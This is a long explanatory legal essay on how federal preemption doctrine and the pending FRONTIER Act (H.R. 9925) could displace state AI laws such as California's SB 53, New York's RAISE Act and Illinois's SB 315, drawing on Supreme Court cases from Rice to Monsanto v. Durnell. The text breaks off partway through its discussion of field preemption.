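# Federal preemption of state law and how it could apply to state AI regulation

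## What preemption is and which federal acts can cause it

Preemption is the rule of US constitutional law under which a valid federal law displaces a state law. It is why states cannot set air fares, and drug makers, car makers and banks regularly go to court over it. It matters for AI because the states legislated first. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress still had no comprehensive AI statute at the start of December 2026. State legislatures had by then passed dozens of AI laws. Most questions about preemption and AI are therefore about what a federal statute would do to the state laws if Congress passed one, and how far a president could go in displacing them without one.

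Three of the state laws deal with frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

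New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It too requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) described this requirement as a first for any state.

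### The Supremacy Clause and the three categories

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". It requires judges to apply federal law when a state law conflicts with it. The state law stays on the books, but nobody can enforce it to the extent that it conflicts with federal law.

Courts sort preemption into three categories. In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly bars certain state laws. In field preemption, a court infers that federal law bars states from regulating a subject at all, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. In conflict preemption, a court infers that federal law displaces a state law because a person cannot obey both (impossibility) or because the state law frustrates the purposes of the federal one (obstacle preemption).

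Courts usually consider express preemption first, then field, then conflict, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three restaurant workers, none of them authorized to work in the United States, of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. The workers argued that the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 preempted the Kansas fraud laws under which they were convicted. The Court began with the Act's express preemption clause, which bars state penalties on people who employ or recruit unauthorized workers but does not mention the workers themselves. It then considered a second provision, which restricts the use of information "contained in" the federal work-authorization form, and held that this does not restrict every use of a Social Security number that also appears on the form. Finally, the Court rejected the field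 and conflict preemption arguments and let the convictions stand.

A federal law can also leave the states some room to regulate by setting either a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor because employers must pay at least that rate, but a state may require more. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. If Congress barred states from requiring more than the federal wage, every higher state minimum would be preempted. Much of the argument over AI preemption is about whether Congress should set a floor or a ceiling.

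When the text of a federal act is unclear, courts start with a presumption against preemption. They assume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers, such as those over health, safety and fraud, unless that purpose is clear. The wording comes from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947). The law firm Benesch, in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today* (2026), expects the presumption to protect many state AI laws because legislatures based them on those traditional powers and aimed them at particular harms.

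The presumption against preemption does not apply when a federal statute contains an express preemption clause. The Supreme Court held this in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Puerto Rico had passed a law letting its public utilities restructure their debts, and creditors pointed to a clause in the federal Bankruptcy Code that forbids states to do so. The Court read the clause for its plain meaning and ruled against Puerto Rico. So if Congress puts an express clause into an AI statute, a state defending SB 53 should not count on courts resolving ambiguity in its favor. It will have to show that the clause's text does not cover its law.

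### What has the power to preempt

Preemption requires a federal law. In *Kansas v. Garcia*, the Court wrote that the federal restriction or right must come from the Constitution or from "a valid statute enacted by Congress", quoting an earlier statement that there is no preemption "*in vacuo*" (in a vacuum). The workers also argued that Kansas was interfering with the federal government's choices about whom to prosecute, but this argument failed too. The Supremacy Clause gives supremacy to federal laws, not to the preferences of federal officials. As SCOTUSblog quoted the opinion, the chance that a state might upset federal enforcement priorities "is not enough to provide a basis for preemption".

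Agency rules can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency the power to make rules that bind like statutes. The leading case is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates interstate communications, had tried to override how states calculated depreciation on telephone equipment when they set local rates. But the Communications Act expressly reserved local rates to the states, and the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to preempt state law, until Congress gives it that power. The FCC's belief that its own method was better for the industry made no difference.

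The FCC met the same obstacle in 2019. It had repealed its net-neutrality rules, saying it lacked the authority to impose them, and had also barred states from writing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC*, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the ban on state rules, which shows how hard it is for an agency to preempt state law on a subject it says it has no power to regulate.

### The executive order of December 2025

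President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, calling for one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of fifty state standards. Congress had not passed such a standard, so the order relies on federal agencies. According to Benesch, Trump directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws risked losing federal broadband grants. The FCC was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override state requirements, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when its own statute preempts state laws on AI outputs. White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

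That last instruction suggests the order cannot preempt state law itself, since a president who could preempt by order would not need a bill. Some executive orders carry the force of law because they rest on a power that Congress delegated. This one directs federal officials and imposes no duty on AI developers, so a state law has nothing in it to conflict with. The threat to broadband money puts real pressure on states, but it is not preemption, because a state that gives up the grant keeps its law.

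Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in a January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). This alone did not change any company's obligations. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which Commerce refers a state law, the Justice Department sues and a court grants an injunction. In practice, the department went to court on April 24 without waiting for a referral. Commerce's list of state laws was due on March 11, 2026, but it was still not public when Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) after the department's court action.

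The Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed on April 9 to stop a Colorado law. The law, due to take effect on June 30, required developers and users of AI systems to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to Barnes & Thornburg (2026), the department's complaint rests on the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee against discrimination by the states. It does not plead preemption. The department objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

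No ruling on that theory came before the law changed. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, because the legislature might amend the law. A magistrate judge then barred penalties until two weeks after any decision on an injunction, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). By July Colorado had abandoned the version under attack. (Arnold & Porter (2026) call the Act "since-revised"; Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, has it as repealed.)

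The federal government played a smaller part in a second case. Minnesota had banned AI tools that let users create fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI sued in July on First Amendment grounds. The Justice Department filed a statement that took no side on xAI's request for an injunction but argued that the Minnesota law reaches further than federal law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That may well be true, but it does little to show preemption, because states can go further than a federal law that sets only a minimum standard. The trial judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited too long, and did not discuss the merits (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On October 2, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the case proceeds (MPR News, 2026,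 *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*).

In the order's first year, litigation led to a pause and a temporary block, but neither was a ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law. An equal protection victory in Colorado would not have affected a frontier law like SB 53, which has no comparable duty about discrimination. A free-speech ruling could come closer to affecting it, because SB 53 compels companies to publish information, but the Minnesota dispute is about a ban on making images.

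The FTC did assert preemption, in a proposed policy statement published on July 1, 2026. President Trump had told the agency to explain when the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts "state laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026). The FTC reasons that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal deceives them. A state law that requires this steering would therefore require deception, and the FTC (2026) concludes, using Colorado as its example, that federal law impliedly preempts it to the extent that the two conflict.

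Privacy and civil-liberties groups objected at once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced and that its proposal violates the First Amendment. The privacy group EPIC (2026) added that obeying a consumer-protection law is not deception. Unlike the executive order, the FTC's argument rests on a statute. A state law that truly required deception would conflict with Section 5 whether or not the FTC issued a statement. But the statement itself adds no legal force, since Steptoe notes that the FTC framed it as guidance rather than a rule, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute as they did before 2024. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that tells its users how it adjusts its outputs, because that company can follow the state law without deceiving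 anyone. Even if a court accepted the whole theory, it would hardly affect SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which mainly require published plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, none of which requires a model to change its answers.

An FCC disclosure standard would be closer to the subject of the frontier laws. But to preempt them, the FCC would have to find authority over AI developers in a statute that Congress wrote for communication by wire and radio. Its losses in 1986 and 2019 suggest that courts might reject such a claim.

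The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 does not displace state law either, because it is a set of voluntary commitments and contains no federal law for a state law to conflict with. "What's In A Name?" (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) discusses the accord.

### The moratorium of 2025 and the private-actor rule

Congress can preempt state law by regulating people, but not by giving orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court applied this limit, called the anticommandeering doctrine, in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), when New Jersey wanted to authorize sports gambling and a 1992 federal statute forbade states to do so. The Court struck down the ban. Its defenders had argued that forbidding a state to enact a law is milder than requiring it to enact one, but the Court called that distinction "empty".

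The Court said the gambling ban could not be upheld as preemption. As The Daily Signal summarized in *Supreme Court Rules for Federalism in Sports Betting Case*, the Court requires a preempting law to exercise a power that the Constitution gives to Congress and to regulate private actors rather than states. The ban did not meet the second condition because it restricted only legislatures and gave bettors and casinos no duties or rights.

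This question arose for AI in the summer of 2025, after the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The clause put no federal AI rules in their place. Senate drafters turned it into a condition on broadband money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, and no court ever ruled on it.

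Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, think the original version had a constitutional problem. They read *Murphy* to mean that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it. They add that Congress has seldom preempted state law without a federal replacement. Their reading is supported by one of the Court's reasons for the doctrine, which is that voters should know whom to blame. A voter harmed by an unregulated AI product might well blame the state legislature, even though Congress had barred it from acting.

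Defenders of a moratorium have a serious reply from the same opinion. In *Murphy* the Court also discussed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states to enforce laws on airline prices, routes and services. That clause is addressed to states, as the gambling ban was, but the Court approved it because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints. Defenders can say that a moratorium gives AI developers a similar right to build and sell models free of state AI regulation. Congress has also barred state taxes on internet access since 1998 without replacing them with a federal tax.

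The reply is weak on the phrase about federal constraints, because airlines remained under federal regulation after 1978, while AI developers under the moratorium would have had general federal law and no AI rules. It is unsettled whether a right to be left alone is enough for *Murphy*. The defenders are probably right that it is, since the Court told judges to look past a clause's phrasing to its effect on private parties, and the effect on developers would have been large. But a drafter could easily avoid the risk by writing the right into the statute or by attaching the preemption to real federal duties.

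Drafters in Congress have since taken the second course. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from regulating model development. The technology industry says it also wants a federal standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told a panel in December that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective", Keith reported. Rules that bind developers directly would meet the private-actor condition. The courts would then have to decide what the preemption clause covers.

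## Express preemption: how a clause in a federal AI law would set a floor or a ceiling

To interpret an express preemption clause, courts look at the subject it covers and the words that tie a state law to that subject, such as "relating to" or "specifically regulating". They then read the savings clause, if there is one, which lists the kinds of state law that survive. Changing a word or two in any of these parts can decide whether a law like SB 53 is preempted.

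"Relating to" is about the broadest wording Congress uses to preempt state law. The Airline Deregulation Act uses the phrase in its ban on state regulation of fares. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), state attorneys general wanted to use their consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. The Supreme Court stopped them, even though the laws were not written for airlines, because rules about advertising fares have a connection with fares. An AI clause with the same wording could stop a state from applying an ordinary consumer-protection law to a chatbot.

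A clause about laws "specifically regulating" AI is narrower, because it would not preempt laws that cover AI only as one product among many. A clause about laws that "expressly regulate" AI might be narrower still. Read literally, it would not preempt a law that affected only AI developers but never mentioned AI.

States can't easily avoid a preemption clause by rewording their laws, though. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars them from adding to or changing the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had told slaughterhouses not to buy or butcher pigs that could not walk, and not to sell their meat. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the state defended the sales ban as a rule about meat that applied only after slaughter. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that the ban was meant to make slaughterhouses treat the animals as California wished,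 and that if such bans were allowed, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked. By the same logic, if a federal clause preempted SB 53's safety disclosure rules, California could not keep them in force by banning the sale of models whose developers had published no safety framework.

### The Roundup case

The Supreme Court's most recent major decision on an express preemption clause is *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because Monsanto had put no cancer warning on the label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved that label after repeatedly concluding that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, is not likely to cause cancer. The federal pesticide statute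 forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

The Court ruled for Monsanto by 7 votes to 2. It reasoned that a jury verdict counts as a state requirement because it holds the company to a standard for its label. The federal requirement was the approved label itself, which Monsanto had to use until the EPA approved or required a change. Durnell argued that Missouri and federal law both demand adequate warnings, so his claim added nothing to the federal requirement. The Court thought this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality", because Missouri law would require a cancer warning that the EPA did not.

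Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. IRMI summarizes the dissent as arguing that EPA registration is not itself a binding labeling requirement, and that a state claim equivalent to the federal ban on misbranding should survive. According to News From The States, Jackson also objected that the majority put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection.

The ruling has two limits that matter for AI. First, the Court kept an earlier distinction between a label's safety claims, which the EPA reviews, and its claims about how well a pesticide works, which the EPA does not review. States may still police claims about how well a pesticide works, so under this kind of clause the ceiling covers only what the federal agency has decided. Second, the Court noted that the pesticide statute lets states regulate sale and use, so a state that cannot change Roundup's label could still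 ban the product.

If Congress borrowed the pesticide wording for AI, the states' room to regulate would therefore depend largely on how specific the federal rules were. A federal agency that approved each developer's safety framework line by line would leave them little room. An agency that set only general requirements would leave more, because a developer would find it harder to show that the agency had considered and rejected an extra safeguard. The two AI bills of 2026 would instead bar state laws by subject.

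### The June draft and section 9

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a June 2026 House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. If it lapsed, states could enforce the displaced laws again.

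The draft's savings clause protects laws of general applicability, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws about activities "upon or after" deployment. SB 53 is hard to classify under that last exception. Its safety frameworks mostly concern testing and decisions before release, so the ban probably covers them, but a duty to report an accident involving a released model seems to regulate activity after deployment. A document from Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The document also listed California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as preempted.

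The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors reworked it over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to a release republished by Capitol Releases. The result was the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July as H.R. 9925. Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

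- *Risk transparency*: what a developer must disclose about catastrophic risks, including its safety policies and test results.
- *Outside audits*: any assessment or certification by a third party of how a developer handles catastrophic risks.
- *Incident reporting*: what a developer must report to a government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

This covers much less than "development". AB 2013 would probably survive, because a summary of training data falls within section 9 only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, since a ban on punishing employees is not a disclosure by the developer, an audit or an incident report. That protection would matter more if the bill passed, because Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical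 Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Section 9 goes further than the draft in one respect, which is that it has no expiry date.

The incident-reporting area is also wider than the other two. The transparency and audit provisions are limited to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. The incident provision covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit. If a state required developers to report suicides linked to their chatbots, a developer could argue that section 9 displaces the duty. The state would answer that the provision's heading refers to "frontier AI" and that its examples, such as stolen model weights and loss of control, are unlike chatbot-linked suicides. The state probably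 has the better argument, but clearer drafting could have avoided the dispute.

Section 9 then lists what states keep:

- They may enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.
- They may regulate how deployers and users employ AI systems, provided they impose no substantive obligations on developers about building, testing or releasing models.
- They may protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI.
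- They may set rules for the AI systems that state governments buy and use.

The protection for general laws is likely to keep negligence suits from being preempted, because negligence law applies to everyone, not just AI developers. After the Roundup case, a developer could argue that a verdict for failing to warn about a catastrophic risk is a state "requirement" to disclose. The June draft settled the question more plainly by naming common-law remedies.

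The purchasing exception may be the most useful one for a state whose frontier law is preempted. California could try refusing to buy models from any developer that had not published a safety framework meeting the state's specifications. Section 9's purchasing exception, unlike its exception for deployers and users, has no proviso about developers. A developer would cite *National Meat* and argue that such a rule reimposes SB 53 through purchasing. But the federal meat statute in that case had no exception for a state's own purchases.

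### What "new" means

The word "new" in section 9 could decide whether the bill displaces the existing frontier laws. Most readers would take a new obligation to mean one that a state creates after the federal act passes. On this reading, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all survive because the states have already enacted them, but later amendments that added duties would not.

Some of the wording supports that reading. The June draft barred states from continuing a law in effect, as do the federal clauses on pesticide labels and medical devices. Section 9 omits those words and bars states only from adopting or enforcing one. The word "enforce" does not settle the matter, because it could refer only to laws that a state adopts later in defiance of the ban.

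Reading "new" to exempt laws already enacted would conflict with the sponsors' stated purpose. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that the clause is "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Under that reading, the clause would preempt none of them.

A court could avoid this result by reading "new" as "additional to the federal obligations". A state could then keep a duty that matched the federal one, but could not demand more. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would be preempted if the federal deadline were longer. Even if the deadlines matched, the state duty might be preempted, because filing a second report with a state agency is extra work. A developer's lawyers would choose this reading, probably because it gives "new" a function and lets the clause preempt the laws it targets.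 But it strains the meaning of "new", and judges who put the text first give little weight to a sponsor's summary. Because the outcome is uncertain, a careful Congress would replace the word with either a cut-off date or the older formula about laws continuing in effect.

Congress could instead set a floor that kept stronger state standards. The table shows how the June draft, section 9 and such a floor would apply to four state laws. One of them, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), bars people from developing or deploying AI systems for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Another, California's SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to take precautions against suicide and give extra protection to minors.

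| State law | June draft | Section 9 of H.R. 9925 | A floor that keeps stronger state standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks probably displaced; incident reports uncertain | Uncertain for frameworks and incident reports (depends on "new"); whistleblower protection probably survives | Survives where it is stronger |
| AB 2013 | Displaced, according to Trahan's office | Probably survives | Probably survives |
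| TRAIGA | Uncertain for development; survives for deployment | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| SB 243 | Probably survives | Protection of minors survives; the rest probably does | Probably survives |

It is unclear whether TRAIGA would survive under the June draft, because TRAIGA expressly restricts AI development, among other things, and the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" may well cover that. TRAIGA is more likely to survive under section 9, which does not address the purposes for which people build AI.

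### The case for a ceiling and the case for a floor

Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Representative Peters, who supports the bill, also prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". Under a floor, a developer that sells nationwide has to meet the strictest rule of any large state, so one legislature can in effect set policy for the country. The developer may also have to prepare different reports on the same incident for several agencies.

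The Supreme Court gave a similar reason for uniform labels in the Roundup case, writing that selling a product nationwide with a single label can matter to an efficient market. The argument is weaker for safety disclosures. A manufacturer cannot easily label weedkiller differently for Missouri and Kansas, but an AI developer can write one safety framework that satisfies California, New York and Illinois, as long as their demands do not contradict one another. Uniformity matters more for audits, because each state could require its own method and auditor.

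Supporters of a floor answer that it lets states respond to harms that Congress did not foresee. The legal scholar William Buzbee made the general argument about risk regulation in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007). He argued that floors and ceilings are different kinds of choice. A floor leaves states and courts free to add protection, so they can compensate for mistakes in the federal standard. Under a ceiling, nobody else may improve on the federal standard, even if it is too weak, becomes outdated, or reflects industry pressure.

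This worry applies to the FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. States might be able to act first, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models and so may unintentionally leave smaller models outside its bans on state transparency and audit rules.

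Defenders of the bill can point to its provisions for staying current. The Commerce Department would have to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, and the Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Durnell*, answering concerns about outdated labels by listing the EPA's powers to demand new data and change labels. The bill would also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office (2026) had described the same arrangement in the June draft as a single standard with several enforcers, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". State enforcement would help if the federal government failed to enforce good rules, but not if the rules themselves were poor, which was Buzbee's concern.

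Trahan's office compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act, which lets states enforce federal standards and generally also lets them set stricter limits for factories and power plants. The June draft and section 9 would let states enforce federal standards but not set stricter ones, so the comparison helps the other side at least as much.

Applying a floor requires deciding when a state rule is "stronger". This is easy for a minimum wage, because one number is higher than the other, but AI rules often differ in kind. Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal FRONTIER Act, for example, is stronger for every company, because their thresholds differ. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A frontier developer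 with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would face California's heaviest duties but not the federal duties for large developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would face those federal duties but not California's heaviest ones.

The same difficulty arises if a state requires faster reports on fewer kinds of incident, or an audit instead of a published framework. A court could compare the state and federal laws provision by provision and keep whichever state duties went further. Developers would then face the strictest parts of both laws, a combination that neither legislature designed. The court could instead compare the laws as a whole, but judges would then have to decide whether an audit is worth more than a shorter deadline.

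The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can obtain a waiver if its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. California makes that judgment first, and the EPA reviews it. A federal AI law could give the Commerce Department the EPA's role. State standards would then depend partly on who runs the department. Disputes over California's car waivers have followed changes of president for years.

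## Field preemption: when federal law leaves the states no room

A state law that no preemption clause covers can still be preempted if federal law has taken over its whole subject, which lawyers call "occupying the field." Congress rarely says that it has occupied a field, so courts infer it from the statute, and much of the argument is about how wide the field is.

### The grain warehouse case

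The standard test comes from a dispute over grain storage. In 1944 Rice, a grain-dealing partnership, complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission that the operators of the warehouses it used charged excessive rates, kept unsafe elevators and mixed customers' good grain with inferior grain of their own. The operators held federal licenses under the United States Warehouse Act and argued that this exempted them from the state commission's authority.

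The Act originally gave way to state law. That bothered bankers, who lent money against warehouse receipts and had to follow the laws of 48 states to know whether a receipt was good security. In 1931 Congress made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority "exclusive with respect to all persons securing a license". The U.S. Supreme Court concluded in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947) that only the federal regulator had authority over a licensed operator on matters the Act dealt with, even where the Act was milder than state law. For example, Illinois wanted to stop operators from trading in grain while they stored other people's, but the federal rules, which mainly required operators to disclose it, prevailed. Illinois lost its power over nine of the matters in Rice's complaint but kept it over three that the Act did not cover, such as approving the operators' longer-term securities.

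The opinion gave courts two signs of an occupied field. Federal regulation may be "so pervasive" that Congress must have left the states no room to supplement it, or an act of Congress may touch a subject in which the federal interest is "so dominant" that courts assume the states are excluded. Either sign has to be strong enough to overcome the presumption against preemption.

*Rice* was an easier case than these phrases suggest, because the statute contained the word "exclusive." Justice Frankfurter still dissented. Illinois had not yet ordered the warehouses to do anything, and he thought the Court should wait to see what the state would require.

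### Arizona's immigration law

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. United States* (2012). The federal government had sued to stop four provisions of an Arizona immigration law, S.B. 1070, before they took effect. The Court held that three of them were preempted, but only one because federal law occupied the field.

That provision, section 3, made it a state crime for noncitizens to fail to complete or carry the registration papers that federal law requires. Arizona argued that it was only enforcing the federal standard. The Court held that Congress had created a complete registration system with its own penalties, so states could not add even matching rules. It relied on *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), in which it had stopped Pennsylvania from running its own register of noncitizens, partly because registration affected foreign relations. If section 3 stood, every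 state could prosecute people whom federal officials had decided not to charge.

The Court struck down two other provisions as obstacles to federal law. Section 5(C) made it a crime for unauthorized immigrants to seek or do work. When Congress wrote the 1986 immigration act, it considered and rejected criminal penalties for these workers, choosing to punish employers instead. Section 6 let state police arrest people without a warrant if they had probable cause to think an offense made them removable from the country. This gave state officers more power to arrest than Congress had given trained federal officers.

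Section 2(B) survived for the time being. It required officers to check the immigration status of people they had stopped or arrested if they reasonably suspected those people were in the country unlawfully. Congress had encouraged states to share this kind of information. The challengers feared that police would hold people longer just to finish the check, but the Court would not assume this before Arizona's own courts had interpreted the provision.

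Justice Thomas, who dissented in part from the Supreme Court's ruling, would not have found that federal law occupied the field even for registration. He noted that the Court had often rejected field preemption in recent cases where the statute did not expressly require it. The Court rejected a field preemption argument again in *Kansas v. Garcia* in 2020.

### Where nuclear regulation ends

Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet states have won three of the best-known cases about it. The first, *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), concerned a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court agreed that states may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants. But California said it was worried about cost, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down. Route Fifty's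 *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019) recounts that the Court upheld the law only after taking this economic purpose into account. The same ban would have failed if California had adopted it for safety reasons.

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court ruled 5 to 4 that federal law did not bar punitive damages against the company that ran a plutonium plant in Oklahoma. Karen Silkwood had been contaminated while working at the plant. After she died in a car crash, her father sued the company, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. Such damages closely resemble safety regulation, because they penalize a company for running its plant badly. The Court allowed them because Congress had assumed that people injured by nuclear accidents could still sue under state law.

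In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against a company that challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining because it wanted to mine a deposit at Coles Hill. The company argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the only regulator in the field. But under the Atomic Energy Act, the commission's authority begins only after uranium's "removal from its place of deposit in nature" (quoted in Midpage's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren*), and mining comes before that point.

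The company also argued that Virginia's real concern was the later milling of the ore and the waste it leaves, which the commission does regulate. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to look into the legislature's motives. Three others agreed with the result, but Justice Ginsburg wrote for them that his discussion of motive went "well beyond the confines of this case", as Ballotpedia's *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* quotes her. The three dissenters thought a state should not be able to use a mining ban to regulate milling indirectly. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concluded that the role of legislative purpose was still unsettled.

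### Why no federal law occupies the field of AI today

Federal regulation of AI is far from pervasive. Jung (2026) found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that by June 2026 only the Justice Department had met its deadline under the December 2025 executive order. The FTC has since proposed its policy statement, but only as guidance. None of this creates federal rules for building or releasing a model.

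Federal involvement was at a similar stage in *De Canas v. Bica* (1976), which the Court discussed in the Arizona case. California had penalized employers for hiring unauthorized immigrants, and the Court let the law stand because Congress then had no more than "a peripheral concern" with the subject. Ten years later Congress passed a comprehensive act that left the states less room to regulate. The same could happen with AI, but only if Congress passed a law.

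National security concerns do not make up for the lack of a federal statute, because without one a court has nothing to enforce against a state. The federal interest in keeping AI from helping someone build a biological weapon is obviously strong. But *Rice* refers to an act of Congress that touches a field of dominant federal interest, and *Hines* involved a complete registration statute as well as a concern about foreign relations.

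The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would write the existing federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into statute. The center would help agencies develop voluntary best practices for AI. Jung argues that this would let the agencies occupy the whole field and so displace state AI laws by implication.

That argument seems hasty. In *Rice*, the states lost authority only over the matters that the federal act regulated, and a voluntary practice doesn't regulate anyone. Congress can preempt state law by deliberately leaving something unregulated, but the Arizona opinion, quoting an earlier case, tied that inference to "inaction joined with action", meaning a gap Congress intentionally left inside a comprehensive scheme. The argument would become serious only if the agencies issued binding rules under powers Congress had given them.

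### Whether H.R. 9925 would occupy a field

The FRONTIER Act would give developers a much better case for field preemption. The field it could plausibly occupy is catastrophic risk from frontier models, not AI regulation as a whole, because its duties fall on frontier developers.

A developer would probably start with the audits. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House, every large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months. The department could order extra assessments at any time.

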